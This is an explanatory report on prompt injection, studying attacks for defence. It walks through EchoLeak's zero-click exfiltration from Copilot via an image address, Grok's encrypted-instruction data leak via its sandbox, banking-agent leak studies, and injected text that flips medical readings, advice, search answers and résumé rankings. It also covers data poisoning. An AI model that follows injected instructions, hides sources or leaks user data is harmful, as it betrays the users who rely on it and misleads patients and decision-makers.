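The attack began with such an email. The victim did not have to open it, click on anything or install anything. The researchers had written the email to cover many routine office subjects, such as leave and the induction of new staff, so that Copilot's search was likely to retrieve it when the victim later asked an ordinary work question. Copilot then had the question, the company's own documents and the stranger's email in a single context. The email contained an instruction to take the most sensitive information from that context and put it into the address of an image. When the victim's browser tried to load the image, it sent the information outside the company.

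Aim accurately calls this a "zero-click" attack, but the term is easy to misread. In *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, Goldman (2025) writes that Copilot scans emails in the background and acts on the hidden instructions it finds, which would mean the victim need not use Copilot at all. Ravia, however, describes a search that starts when the user asks something, and his team's effort to match likely questions makes sense only if he is right. An employee who never asked Copilot anything was presumably safe from this particular attack.

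Four safeguards failed along the way:

- A classifier that screens incoming text for injections passed the email, which read like a message to a human employee and never mentioned AI.
- A filter that removes outside links from Copilot's answers did not recognise every way of writing one.
- A rule in the browser allowed images only from approved servers, but one approved Microsoft service would fetch an outside address on the browser's behalf.
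- Copilot normally names the documents behind an answer, but the email included an instruction not to mention it, so the victim had no obvious way to trace the leak.

The failures of the link filter and the list of approved servers were ordinary software faults. If either safeguard had worked, the model could have followed every instruction in the email without leaking any data. The researchers first got past the list through SharePoint, but this worked only if the victim accepted an invitation to an unfamiliar site. They kept looking until they found a Teams service that didn't require this step.

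The attacker could reach anything in Copilot's context. According to Ravia, this included the whole chat history, whatever Copilot had retrieved for the question, and details loaded in advance, such as the names of the user and the organisation. The attacker could not browse the company's servers for a chosen file and had to rely on what the victim's own questions brought up.

Aim calls the underlying fault an "LLM scope violation", in which instructions from an untrusted source make a model use trusted data without the user's consent. It is another version of the confused deputy problem, because the email's author had no right to see the company's files but could reach them through Copilot's access.

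#### The repair, and whether anyone lost data

Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Adir Gruss, a co-founder of Aim Security, told Goldman that Microsoft attempted a fix in April and found further problems in May. Microsoft finished the patch that month, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, and Aim published its findings on 11 June. Gruss considered five months very long for such a fix. He attributed the delay partly to the time needed to find the right teams at Microsoft and explain a new type of flaw to them. Customers had nothing to install because Microsoft runs the service and fixed it centrally. Microsoft did not specify in its statement to Fortune which of the gaps it had closed.

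The flaw has no known victims. Microsoft told Fortune that Aim had reported the issue in time for a fix "before our customers were impacted". exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a copy of Microsoft's advisory, rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10 and lists "No" under exploitation. Ravia also knew of no affected customers. *EchoLeak* (2025), an academic case study, reports the same but cites Aim, so it is not independent evidence.

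Any stolen data would have passed through Microsoft's servers, so Microsoft was in the best position to look for signs of an attack, while a customer watching its own network might have noticed only routine traffic to Microsoft. Outsiders therefore have to rely on Microsoft's account, though Aim had no obvious reason to understate the problem. On this evidence, EchoLeak is a demonstrated vulnerability with no known attempts to exploit it and no confirmed loss of data.

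Copilot still had such flaws after the repair. Microsoft's 2026 advisory *CVE 2026 42824* describes one that could let an unauthorised attacker obtain information over a network. In August 2026, Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* mentioned a demonstration from that week in which researchers got Copilot to send out a password from a user's inbox.

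### The Grok leak of August 2026

That article mainly covered an attack on Grok that used a web page and a tool call instead of an email and an image. *Grok chat history leak* (2026), a post by Adversa AI, which sells security for AI agents, reports that the attack worked on Grok's public website.

The attack starts when a user asks Grok to summarise a page that contains the attacker's instructions in encrypted form, along with the key and directions for decrypting them. A filter that only reads text does not flag the encrypted passage. Grok decrypts it by running a small program in a sandbox, an area isolated from the rest of the system, so the instructions enter the context as output from Grok's own tool. Adversa AI argues that the model trusts such output more than the same words on a web page. Grok then follows the instructions by putting private details from the session into a web address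 and opening it with its browsing tool, without warning the user.

Xakep's *Исследователи обошли защиту Grok и Gemini, отправляя ИИ зашифрованные промпты* (2026) reports that the stolen data consisted of the current conversation and the user's name, approximate location and subscription type. The researchers tested only the conversation open at the time and did not investigate whether they could reach other chats or Grok's memory, although the phrase "chat histories" in Adversa's headline may suggest every conversation the user has had with Grok.

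They made 20 attempts with Grok 4.5 Fast from June 2026 onwards, and about 40% succeeded. With so few attempts, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly 22% to 61%. Most failures happened because Grok made mistakes in the decryption, not because it detected an attack, so a model that decrypted more accurately might leak data more often.

Adversa AI reported the flaw to xAI on 3 June and could still reproduce the attack on 19 August. The next day, Ars Technica reported that Grok was still leaking data. Xakep reported no fix or temporary protection by late August.

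Despite the coverage, there is little independent confirmation of Adversa's account. SecurityWeek's *Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini* repeats the account without testing it. It also reports that xAI never responded, whereas The Register, in *Grok chat duped into swallowing injected instructions*, was told that xAI had acknowledged the report but given no date for a fix. Both could be true if xAI confirmed receipt in June and ignored the two messages that followed in August. SpaceX, which had taken over xAI, declined to comment, according to РБК-Україна's *Grok може злити хакерам ваші чати*, a Ukrainian news report that draws on The Register. An acknowledgement from xAI would be the closest thing to independent confirmation, but the press seems to have learned of it from Adversa.

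SecurityWeek discusses criminal use of the technique only as a possibility. Like EchoLeak, the Grok leak is a demonstrated vulnerability with no confirmed victim, but researchers made this one public while it still worked.

An earlier exposure of Grok chats did affect real users, but it did not involve prompt injection. Fortune (2025) found conversations in Google's search results, including at least one that contained a password. Grok's "share" button had put the conversations on public pages that search engines could read.

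### Whether a theft needs all three capabilities

Adversa's researchers also tried their technique on Google's Gemini, and the result gives some evidence that the data theft requires external communication. Gemini decrypted the hidden instructions and followed them, even producing directions for building an incendiary weapon. But Rony Utevsky of Adversa told The Register that the data theft doesn't work on Gemini because its code tool can't access outside websites.

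The comparison isn't a controlled experiment, since Gemini and Grok differ in many other ways, and it covers only one route by which data can leave. EchoLeak shows how a designer can overlook another. The victim's browser provided the external communication, but Copilot itself might have seemed to have none because it could access only the organisation's own resources.

To steal data, an attacker only needs it to end up somewhere they can see, which doesn't have to be external. In a direct injection, the attacker is the user and reads the answer on the screen, so no outside connection is necessary. Adversa got Gemini to reveal its system prompt this way, according to Xakep. An employee could also plant instructions in one shared document and collect a colleague's data from another, without anything leaving the company.

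Theft requires private data, though an injection can do other damage without it, like the false approval in the CV example. But it is hard to build an assistant that holds no private data. The Grok attack took details from the session, without accessing a mailbox or a file. In the Bing Chat test by Greshake and colleagues, the system did not have the journalist's name until it persuaded him to give it. Disconnecting the company's files makes a theft less damaging, but the system will still hold private data because people keep typing it in.

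A stranger who wants to steal private data by injection can reach the model only through untrusted content, though data can also leak without it, through a badly set permission or an agent that does more than it was asked to. The hard part for the developer is deciding which content to distrust. A company may think of a mailbox as its own data, although much of any mailbox is text that outsiders wrote.

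So Willison is right that all three are necessary when a stranger steals someone else's data, provided that "external communication" includes any channel that reaches the attacker. He also writes that an attacker can "easily trick" a system that combines them, but that claim is about how often models obey injected instructions, and it needs measurements to support it.

### A controlled study of a banking agent

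Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents*, built a fictitious banking assistant and tried to steal its customer's data. They used AgentDojo, a simulated environment for testing how agents handle injections. Its banking section has 11 tools and 16 user tasks, such as making payments and summarising statements.

AgentDojo already included some leaks, but only of data inside material the attacker controlled, such as a security code in an email. Alizadeh and colleagues targeted everything the agent had seen while doing its job. They placed a fake customer message in the agent's data, with a request to email certain personal details to an outside address before finishing the task.

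They tested six models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Llama 4. For most of them about 20% of attacks succeeded, and for Llama 4 about 40%. The results depended heavily on which details the message requested:

| Details requested | Result |
|---|---|
| No password, only details such as balance and address | Data leaked in 93% of attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 55% on Llama 4 |
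| Password only | No leaks from any model except Llama 4 |
| Password and one other detail | Only GPT-3.5 Turbo (18.75%) and Llama 4 (12.5%) gave up the password |
| Password and two other details | Every model except GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo gave up the password in at least some attacks |

An average near 20% can therefore hide a model that gives away a balance and address almost every time. Each request ran against only 16 tasks, so 18.75% means three leaked passwords and 12.5% means two. With so few tasks, small differences between models mean little.

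The paper suggests that safety training explains why the models usually withheld passwords. If so, the models weren't recognising the injection. In some sample answers, the agent refuses to give the password and warns about the security risk, but still discloses the balance and city. It reacted to the kind of data requested, not to the fact that a stranger was requesting it. This caution won't protect an address, a salary or a diagnosis unless training has made the model as wary of disclosing those as it is of disclosing passwords.

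These sample answers also raise doubt about how successes were counted. The paper counts an attack as successful if the agent follows the injected instruction and discloses sensitive information without authorisation. But in the sample answers, the details appear in the agent's reply, which normally only the customer would see. If such replies count as successes even when no email is sent, the rates measure how often the model discloses private data and overstate how often an attacker obtains it.

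The attacks also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed properly, by 15 to 50 percentage points for most models. Part of this drop comes from the leaks, because AgentDojo does not credit a task when the agent causes harm along the way.

The researchers then wrote 32 more banking tasks, which brought the total to 48 and covered more than 30 types of personal data. They ran this larger set on GPT-4o alone, and about 15% of attacks succeeded. Attacks succeeded more often when customers had asked for account information, profile changes or security alerts, and less often when they had asked for a payment. The researchers suggest that an injection works better when it resembles the task. An agent already looking up personal records has to depart less from its work to look up one more and pass it on.

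All six models are now old, and the test assumes that the attacker knows how the retrieval system works, an advantage that Alizadeh and colleagues concede is unusual with products in service. But they used simple, well-known attacks. An attack adapted to the bank might do better, as the more elaborate injection did against newer models in the test by Ye and colleagues.

### Why success rates from different tests don't compare

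These percentages measure different things, so Grok's 40% does not mean that it leaks data twice as readily as the average banking agent.

The wording of an injected instruction affects how often it succeeds. Alizadeh and colleagues tested an attack addressed to the model on behalf of the user. It succeeded 12.69% of the time when it named neither, 16.79% when it named both correctly, and 11.1% when it got either name wrong. They also tried four standard phrasings of the attack, and choosing the best one for each task raised the success rate 2.5 percentage points above that of the strongest single phrasing.

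The results for both attacks and defences also depend on which tasks and models are tested. The fall from about 20% to about 15% in the banking study may not be due only to the larger set of tasks, because the first figure comes from six models and the second from GPT-4o. Repeating the customer's request after every tool call stopped every attack in the original 16 tasks but not in the set of 48.

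Researchers also count successes differently. Alizadeh and colleagues recorded a success if any sensitive item leaked, even when the agent withheld the rest. Adversa's researchers counted a success only if the attack completed every stage on a live service, so a decryption error counted as a failure. Adversa's 40% and the banking study's 20% are not directly comparable because the attacks could fail in different ways.

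Finally, the tests cover different parts of the chain. The chance of a theft on one occasion is a product:

P(theft) = P(enter) × P(follow) × P(read) × P(leave)

Each factor is the probability of one of the four steps, given that the steps before it have happened. In the banking study, the hostile text always enters the context and the customer's data is readily available, so the study's rate mostly measures whether the model follows the instruction. An attacker using EchoLeak also needed Copilot's search to retrieve the email and the browser to accept the image's address. If the probability of data leaving is zero, even a model that follows every injected instruction leaks nothing. A fairly resistant model may still leak often if attackers can reach it as many times as they like.

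Repeating an attack makes it much more likely to succeed. If each attempt has a 15% chance and the attempts are independent, at least one of ten will succeed about 80% of the time. In practice they won't be fully independent, because a model that resists a message once is likely to resist it again. But an attacker can change the message, and sending another email costs almost nothing. This is why Willison distrusts products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, a rate he considers a failing grade in web security.

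The number of victims also depends on how often attackers try, so it can't be worked out from a success rate alone. Researchers can scan public web pages for planted instructions, but a scan doesn't show whether those instructions led to any stolen data. It would also miss an attack like EchoLeak, in which the hostile text is in a private mailbox.

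## False and misleading answers caused by injected text

An attacker who controls part of the context can harm a user without taking any data, by changing the answer the user receives. The altered answer may state something false, omit something important or misreport a source, which harms the user who trusts it. NIST calls this an integrity violation, in which the attack turns a system against its intended purpose and makes it produce output that serves the attacker.

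An omission can do as much damage as a false statement. Suppose someone asks for a summary of a report on a new medicine, and the report contains a hidden instruction to leave out the side effects. Every sentence in the summary may be true, but the reader will think the medicine is safer than it is.

### How an injection changes an answer

People ask for summaries to avoid reading the original, so they are unlikely to notice a discrepancy. If a document contains an instruction addressed to the model, the model may follow it and still summarise the rest accurately. A reader who checks one or two sentences against the original will probably find them correct.

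A search tool chooses which pages to read and combines them into one answer, so a reader can't easily tell which page a claim came from. Opening the linked page may not help, because the site's owner can write the instruction in white text on a white background. The owner can hide it more thoroughly by having the website recognise an AI search tool and give it a different page from the one people see, as the security company Tenable showed in 2025.

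Images can also carry instructions. A vision-language model accepts pictures as well as text, and it reads any writing in a picture, including writing too faint or small for a person to notice. Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, point out that hospitals often receive scans from outside radiologists, on a disc or through a server, and would probably send them to an AI company for analysis. Someone could add text to a scan at several points on the way. If that text misled the model, the doctor would still receive a fluent report in the usual format, with no error message, because the software would not have malfunctioned.

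### Hallucinated answers and poisoned models

Language models also give false answers when nobody has interfered with them, an error usually called hallucination. CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* describes a February 2025 audit in which researchers asked five chatbots (Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok) 50 health questions each. Just over half of the 250 answers were correct, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and the study's author considered one in five of the wrong ones dangerous. The researchers had written the questions to draw out misinformation, so the error rate on ordinary questions is probably lower.

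To measure the effect of injected text, researchers have to ask the same question with and without it and compare the results. The cause of a false answer may make no difference to the user, and OWASP's Misinformation entry covers false output whether or not an attacker is involved.

Data poisoning, like prompt injection, involves an attacker, but the attack comes during training. NIST considers such attacks difficult because the attacker needs some control over training. An early case was Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter in 2016. Users poisoned it within a day, and Microsoft took it down. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* treats the two kinds of attack as separate threats to medical systems. A poisoned model can give its false answer to anyone until its owner retrains or replaces it, whereas an injection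 affects only answers whose context contains the injected text. An injection is also easier to investigate if the operator has kept the context, because the injected text will be in it.

A model that has learned a falsehood doesn't always act on it. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026) describes two small models trained on false facts about cities. The poisoned version of Google's Gemma gave the false answer to 11 of 12 direct questions. In a later card-choosing task, it picked the card that matched the falsehood on 26 of 300 boards, compared with 8 for a version trained on true facts. The poisoned version of Meta's Llama gave the false answer to 1 of the 12 questions, and its card choices barely changed. These counts come from single runs and depend on how the researchers worded the questions.

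### Cancer images with hidden instructions

Clusmann and colleagues published the best-known medical test of prompt injection in *Nature Communications*. They collected 18 images, three of each of six kinds: CT, MRI and ultrasound scans of the liver, photographs of skin, endoscope images, and microscope images of tissue. Each showed a clearly visible cancer that a laboratory had confirmed. They asked four models to describe each image and fill in a report.

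In the attacks, an added instruction told the model to name the organ but report it as healthy. The researchers put the instruction in the text prompt, in the image itself, or in an earlier image. They varied its visibility, using large clear lettering, low contrast or tiny type. They ran 594 attacks and measured how often the models missed the cancer.

| Model | Cancers missed without injection | Cancers missed with injection | Attack success rate |
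|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% | 33% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% | 67% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% | 51% |

The attack success rate is roughly the rise in missed cancers, so it excludes cancers the model would have missed anyway. Against GPT-4o and Reka Core, text that a person would probably overlook worked about as well as large lettering. Low contrast made the attack much weaker against the two Claude models. An instruction in the preceding image did less harm overall.

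The team also tried to protect the models. Asking them to behave ethically cut the success rate of attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 64.8% to 27.8% but did not help the other three. Having a second copy of the model check the first one's answer and look for malicious content did not help either.

The 594 attacks used only 18 images, so most of them repeat or vary the same few cases. Every image showed cancer, so the study could not test whether an injection makes a model report a cancer that isn't there. The models were also poor at reading medical images to begin with. They identified the organ correctly between 59% and 80% of the time, and a hospital would be unlikely to rely on a system with that accuracy. The results are good evidence that hidden text can reverse a model's reading of an image, but they don't show how many cancers a doctor would miss, because no doctor saw the altered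 reports.

### Injected medical advice

In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (*JAMA Network Open*, 2025), Lee, Jun and colleagues tested how prompt injection affects the advice models give to patients. They ran 12 scenarios on three inexpensive models (GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku). Each model went through each scenario three times with an injection and three times without, for a total of 216 simulated conversations.

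Each conversation had six turns. The simulated patient described a complaint, then asked for treatment in the third turn, where the researchers added the injected text. Some injections adapted to the patient's condition to promote red ginseng or an opioid. Others cited invented studies or guidelines in favour of dangerous treatments, such as thalidomide for nausea in pregnancy, although the drug causes severe birth defects. An attack succeeded if the model gave an unsafe recommendation in the fourth turn.

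The injection led the models to give bad advice in 102 of 108 conversations (94.4%), compared with 4 of 108 without an injection. GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite never resisted. Claude 3 Haiku resisted in 6 of its 36 conversations, including all three about thalidomide. The patient asked in the fifth turn whether the treatment was safe, but the models still gave the bad advice in the sixth turn of 75 conversations (69.4%).

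The paper reports success in 33 of 36 conversations at the highest level of harm and 42 of 45 at the next. These figures appear to be swapped, because the paper lists five scenarios at the highest level and four at the next, each with nine injected conversations. Both rates are above 90%, so the swap makes little difference.

In October 2025, the team repeated the thalidomide scenario on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. This time, code in the browser added hidden instructions to the user's first message before sending it. The attack succeeded in all five runs on GPT-5, all five on Gemini and four of five on Claude. Five runs per model are too few to compare the models, but 14 successes out of 15 show that all three were vulnerable to this attack.

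The attacker's type of access matters more than these rates suggest. In both experiments, the injected text was part of the user's own message, which models give more authority than a web page. An attacker would need something like a malicious browser extension to put it there. An extension that can rewrite a patient's question may also be able to rewrite the answer on the screen, in which case the attacker doesn't need to fool the model.

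### Retrieved documents and surgical video

In *MPIB*, Lee, Jang and Choi (2026) compared the two routes using a benchmark of 9,697 medical items. The benchmark includes both hostile instructions in the user's question and hostile passages in retrieved documents, such as a fake update to a guideline. They tested 13 models with public weights and had another model rate the harm in each answer from 0 to 4.

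Injections in the question did more serious damage than injections in a document. With no defence, Qwen-2.5-72B gave answers that were at least moderately harmful (2 or above) in 77.6% of the cases where the injection was in the question, and seriously harmful (3 or above) in 65.7%. When the injection was in a document, 53.1% of answers were at least moderately harmful, but only 7.8% were seriously harmful. The gap was smaller for some models, such as Llama-3.1-70B, which gave seriously harmful answers to 37.5% of the document attacks. Models trained for medicine were not reliably safer than general ones, and several did worse.

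A single attack success rate can thus include both a badly framed answer and a fatal dose. The benchmark's percentages are also probably too high, because more than a quarter of the ratings were unusable and the researchers counted these as unsafe. Each rate is based on fewer than 70 test cases, and two of the models they tried as judges disagreed about how to rank models on the document attacks. The ratings apply only to the text of the answers, which no patient received.

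Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026), two of whom also worked on the cancer study, extended it to video in *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*. In February 2026, they tested four models on 100 short clips of operations and colonoscopies, repeating each test three times. The questions included whether a clip showed bleeding, a polyp, or a sponge or needle still inside the patient. One attack added a false sentence to the prompt. Another put a false label in the corner of the video, made to look like the output of an automatic detector.

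| Model | Accuracy without injection | With a false sentence in the prompt | With a false label throughout the video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 74% | 26% | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% | 45% | 50% |
| o4-mini-high | 65% | 21% | 24% |
| Qwen 2.5-VL | 70% | 21% | 16% |

Even a label in only the first frame lowered every model's accuracy. The attack also worked in both directions. On ten clips with no bleeding, Qwen's accuracy fell from 70% to 3% when a label falsely indicated bleeding.

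Zhang and colleagues then asked the models to describe the colour, flow, source and quantity of any blood before deciding. The descriptions were also less accurate when the false label was on screen, especially for flow and quantity. The researchers conclude that the label corrupts the model's perception, not just its final decision. This conclusion is uncertain because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer. Either way, a surgeon who reads the explanation to check the answer may find a description that supports the mistake.

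Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most resistant and sometimes warned that the label didn't match the video. Three of the four models were released in 2025, so they are newer than those in the cancer study but not the newest available in 2026. The clips were short and chosen to be clear, with only ten for most questions. The researchers acknowledge that there is little evidence that anyone has carried out such attacks.

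### A false page and a page that gives orders

Most of the injections in the surgical study were false statements rather than commands, such as a claim that no sponge was in the abdomen. This makes prompt injection harder to distinguish from the related problem of a system retrieving a page that is wrong.

Suppose one web page claims that a supplement cures migraine. A second page makes the same claim and also instructs any AI model that reads it to recommend the supplement and ignore other sources. A search tool might give its user the same false answer after reading either page. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* defines prompt injection as input that the model interprets as instructions instead of data, so only the second page would count. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) focuses on authority, describing indirect injection as instructions in outside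 content that influence a system although their source has no legitimate authority to direct it. The search tool may use a page as a source of information, but the page has no authority to give it instructions.

The distinction matters partly because the two problems need different solutions. A model that never followed instructions in retrieved pages would ignore the second page's instruction, but it could still treat the claim on both pages as true, so it would also need to assess how reliable a source is.

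An order can also make a model leave out the other pages in its context, which a false claim usually can't do. A model that reads five good pages and one page with a false claim may still give the right answer, because it can check the claim against the other pages. It loses that check if it follows an order to ignore them.

Models often accept falsehoods even when no instruction tells them to. Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* describes a 2025 experiment in which researchers wrote fictional patient cases that each contained one invented disease, symptom or test. The chatbots repeated the invented detail and often elaborated on it. Medical Economics' *AI chatbots lack skepticism, repeat and expand on user-fed medical misinformation* (2025) reports error rates of up to 83% without safeguards. A one-line warning in the prompt reduced the errors considerably.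 Science-Based Medicine describes a later study that tested 20 models with more than 3.4 million prompts and found that they were far more likely to accept a false medical claim when it was written in a doctor's voice.

Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *The Model Knows Better*, compared injected commands with injected claims. They took 591 exam questions and added to the patient records a passage arguing for a randomly chosen wrong answer. Two of their eight attacks used instructions, and six used persuasion. They counted an attack as successful only when the model answered correctly without the passage and switched to the attacker's answer with it, which excludes questions the model got wrong on its own.

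Across all eight attacks, a single model built on Qwen changed its answer in 28.7% of cases, and one built on Llama in 52.2%. Letting several copies of a model discuss the case like a clinical team did not reliably reduce these changes, because they all read the same altered record. One such team built on Llama changed its answer in 60.9% of cases, more than the single model.

The researchers then applied the best existing defence against each attack on this team design. The defences stopped both kinds of command, but a note attributing the wrong answer to a panel of specialists still succeeded in 31% of cases with Qwen and 44% with Llama. The note contained no instruction for a defence to detect and looked like something a clinician might write.

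When Sakib and colleagues showed models the text that had misled them and asked whether the patient's symptoms and test results supported it, the models answered no in 84–89% of cases. So a lack of medical knowledge doesn't explain most of these errors. The models followed the text when it was part of the record, much as they might follow a command.

Researchers already extend the term "prompt injection" to such text. Sakib and colleagues include persuasive text as well as instructions, provided an attacker inserted it. NIST's list of indirect injection techniques includes planting material in a RAG system's document store so that the system gives a chosen answer to certain questions. These definitions depend on the attacker's intent, which a model can't observe. For example, a false sentence in a patient's record would be an injection if a fraudster added it, but an ordinary error if a doctor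 wrote it by mistake.

It seems reasonable to keep the border but to draw it according to what the text gets the system to do. A search tool is meant to use pages as evidence, so an honest but mistaken page gives it bad evidence without changing how it works, whereas an order to ignore other sources does change how it works. A forged detector reading or an invented panel of specialists lies in between, since it works by claiming an authority that its author lacks. The border is therefore useful for finding the cause of a false answer, but less useful for defence, because an attacker whose commands no longer work can switch to false claims.

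### Tests of AI search tools

In December 2024, The Guardian ran the best-known test of an AI search tool. It built a fake website with reviews of a camera and asked ChatGPT's search tool about the camera. According to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Search Can Be Manipulated With Hidden Text*, ChatGPT gave a normal assessment based on the reviews on a control page without hidden text, but gave a positive one when hidden text on another page instructed it to. heise online's *Hidden hints on websites can poison ChatGPT Search* adds that ChatGPT followed the instruction even when the visible reviews were negative, so a shopper who opened the page could have seen that the answer misreported it.

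OECD's *ChatGPT Search Vulnerable to Manipulation via Hidden Text* (2024), an entry in an AI incident database, also mentions malicious code that led to a financial scam. The entry's summary is AI-generated, and The Guardian's fake camera page had no real customers to mislead.

The Guardian also told ChatGPT which site to visit. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) criticises earlier tests for this kind of shortcut, because they show what happens after a system retrieves a hostile page but not whether an ordinary question would lead the system to that page. The MPIB benchmark and the study by Sakib and colleagues have the same limitation because both start with the hostile text already in the context.

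Zhou, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *SearchInject*, ran 300 scientific queries through three search methods and checked whether a page carrying an injection appeared in the top ten results. It did in 85–94% of cases, depending on the method. A filter that checked for relevance, signs of search manipulation and wording that resembled instructions reduced this to 14–16%. These figures measure how often a model would be exposed to an injection, and the share of false answers could be much lower. Because the filter relies partly on detecting instructions, it may be less effective against a page that only makes false claims.

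Hostile text already appears on the live web. Khodayari and Acharya (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, found instructions to AI systems in web pages and server responses. A small number of templates accounted for most cases, and the targets included search systems and customer-support agents. Some of the text was meant to improve someone's reputation, which could skew an answer even without a false statement. Other text was meant to disrupt AI systems, detect them or keep them from using a site's content, so some website owners may be protecting their own work rather than trying to mislead anyone.

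The search and medical experiments test whether a system retrieves a planted instruction and whether the model follows it. None of them gave altered answers to real patients, doctors or shoppers and recorded what they then believed or did. A surgeon watching the operation can see blood that the model has missed, but a patient asking about nausea at home may have nothing to compare the answer with. To measure how often people are misled, researchers would need to randomly assign them altered or unaltered answers, then record their decisions and whether they checked another source.

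## Biased rankings, reviews and recommendations

OWASP's list of outcomes pairs incorrect outputs with biased ones, which may contain no false statement. The word "biased" has two quite different meanings.

### Tilted judgements and unfair treatment of groups

A biased output may favour an option the attacker prefers, such as one company's product, or treat a social group unfairly, such as by giving women lower scores. Hidden text in a CV causes the first kind of bias because it helps one applicant, whatever their sex or ethnicity, at the expense of the other applicants.

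Models can treat groups unfairly without any injection because of biases learned in training. *Do Large Language Models Discriminate in Hiring Decisions* (An, Acquaye and colleagues, 2024) asked models to write to job applicants with the outcome of their application, changing only the first name. In many settings, the models accepted applicants with White names more often than those with Hispanic names, though the pattern varied with the wording of the request. In *Discrimination by LLMs* (2025), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o instead disfavoured traditional majority groups when making decisions, in both Dutch and English, but showed little bias when summarising text.

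Nearly all the evidence on injection concerns tilted judgements. Very few experiments use added text to make a model treat a group unfairly, and the four that come closest do not test text planted by a stranger:

- *TrustLDM* (2026) tests language diffusion models, which can fill in a blank in the middle of a text. An attacking model writes the words on either side of the blank, aiming to make the target predict a high income for women and a low one for men.
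- *How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory* (2026) works stereotypes into a user's otherwise ordinary questions and studies how they persist in the model's memory.
- *Do LLMs Align Human Values Regarding Social Biases?* (2025) uses a system prompt that tells the model to hate a demographic group, which normally only a developer could write.
- *Architecting Fairness-Aware LLM Interactions* (2026) rewrites users' questions up to four times to draw out a biased answer, and keeps the 262 that succeed.

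None of them tests hidden text in a document that tells a model to mark down everyone from one group. This attack seems possible, since an instruction can name a group as easily as a company, but nobody appears to have published a measurement of it.

### How one document tilts a comparison

A model that compares several options often has all their descriptions in one context, so text injected into one description can affect how the model treats the other options. The person who wrote each description usually has a motive to inject such text, because they want their option to win.

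Injected text can bias a judgement without demanding a particular result. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of AI hiring systems, tested three kinds of instruction in résumés. One asked the model to shortlist the candidate, another claimed that somebody in authority had waived the requirements, and the last asked the model to accept related experience as proof of a required skill. The last only loosens the standard of evidence, and the model can then apply the looser standard carefully and give sensible reasons.

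In an invented example, a housing association asks a model to rank three firms offering to maintain its lifts. It tells the model to give reliability 50% of the weight, price 30% and speed of response 20%. The model marks each firm out of ten on each criterion and adds up the weighted marks. But Cedar, the least reliable firm, has hidden an instruction in its brochure to swap the weights of reliability and speed.

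| Firm (invented) | Reliability | Price | Speed of response | Total before injection | Total after injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 9 | 6 | 6 | 7.5 | 6.6 |
| Birch | 7 | 8 | 7 | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| Cedar | 5 | 7 | 10 | 6.6 | 8.1 |

The model now recommends Cedar. Its stated reasons are that Cedar reaches a stopped lift sooner than the others and charges less than Alder, and that a quick response matters when someone is trapped. It also describes Alder as the most reliable but the slowest to arrive. The ranking is wrong because it reverses the order that follows from the association's priorities, even though each of these statements is defensible and none of the nine marks has changed. If the model reports only the order and its reasons, nobody will see that the weights have changed.

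### Job applicants in pools of ten

*Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (Baxi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how far an injection moves a candidate in a ranking. The researchers wrote synthetic résumés for an IT support job and had two models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-4o-mini, rank ten candidates at a time. In some pools every candidate had five years of experience, while in others half had five years and half had ten. The researchers then added one sentence to one résumé that either praised the candidate or told the model to rank that candidate first.

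| Model | Added sentence | Places gained among equals | Places gained by a weaker candidate in a mixed pool | Places gained by a stronger candidate in a mixed pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Praise | 4.2 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Instruction | 4.1 | 6.5 | 2.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Praise | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Instruction | 2.4 | 2.6 | 1.0 |

Baxi and colleagues conclude that injection works less well on average when candidates differ in quality, and that it occasionally moves a weaker candidate above a stronger one. "Occasionally" seems too mild for DeepSeek with the instruction. If the model normally ranks the five stronger candidates first, a weaker one starts in eighth place on average, and a gain of 6.5 places moves that candidate above most of the stronger ones.

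An applicant who moves up four places in a ranking pushes four others down by one place each. This limits how much candidates can gain when many of them inject text. When about 80% or more of the candidates in an evenly matched pool did so, the gains with DeepSeek fell close to zero, partly because ten candidates can't all move up. Widespread use would still not make the ranking fair to applicants who don't inject text, but the study did not measure the effect on them.

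Years of experience were the only sign of quality in these résumés, and nobody made a hiring decision. So the study shows when a ranking is easy to bias, but its figures may not apply to another job or a larger pool of candidates.

### Product rankings and persuasive sales copy

Sellers have the same incentive as job applicants, and many now edit their product descriptions to rank higher in AI-written recommendations, a practice called generative engine optimisation. In *GEO-Bench*, Nimase, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared 15 ways of doing this. They used 729 items, mostly products, in lists of seven to ten, and changed only the description of the item they wanted to promote. Their main ranker was Llama-3.1-8B, a small model with public weights.

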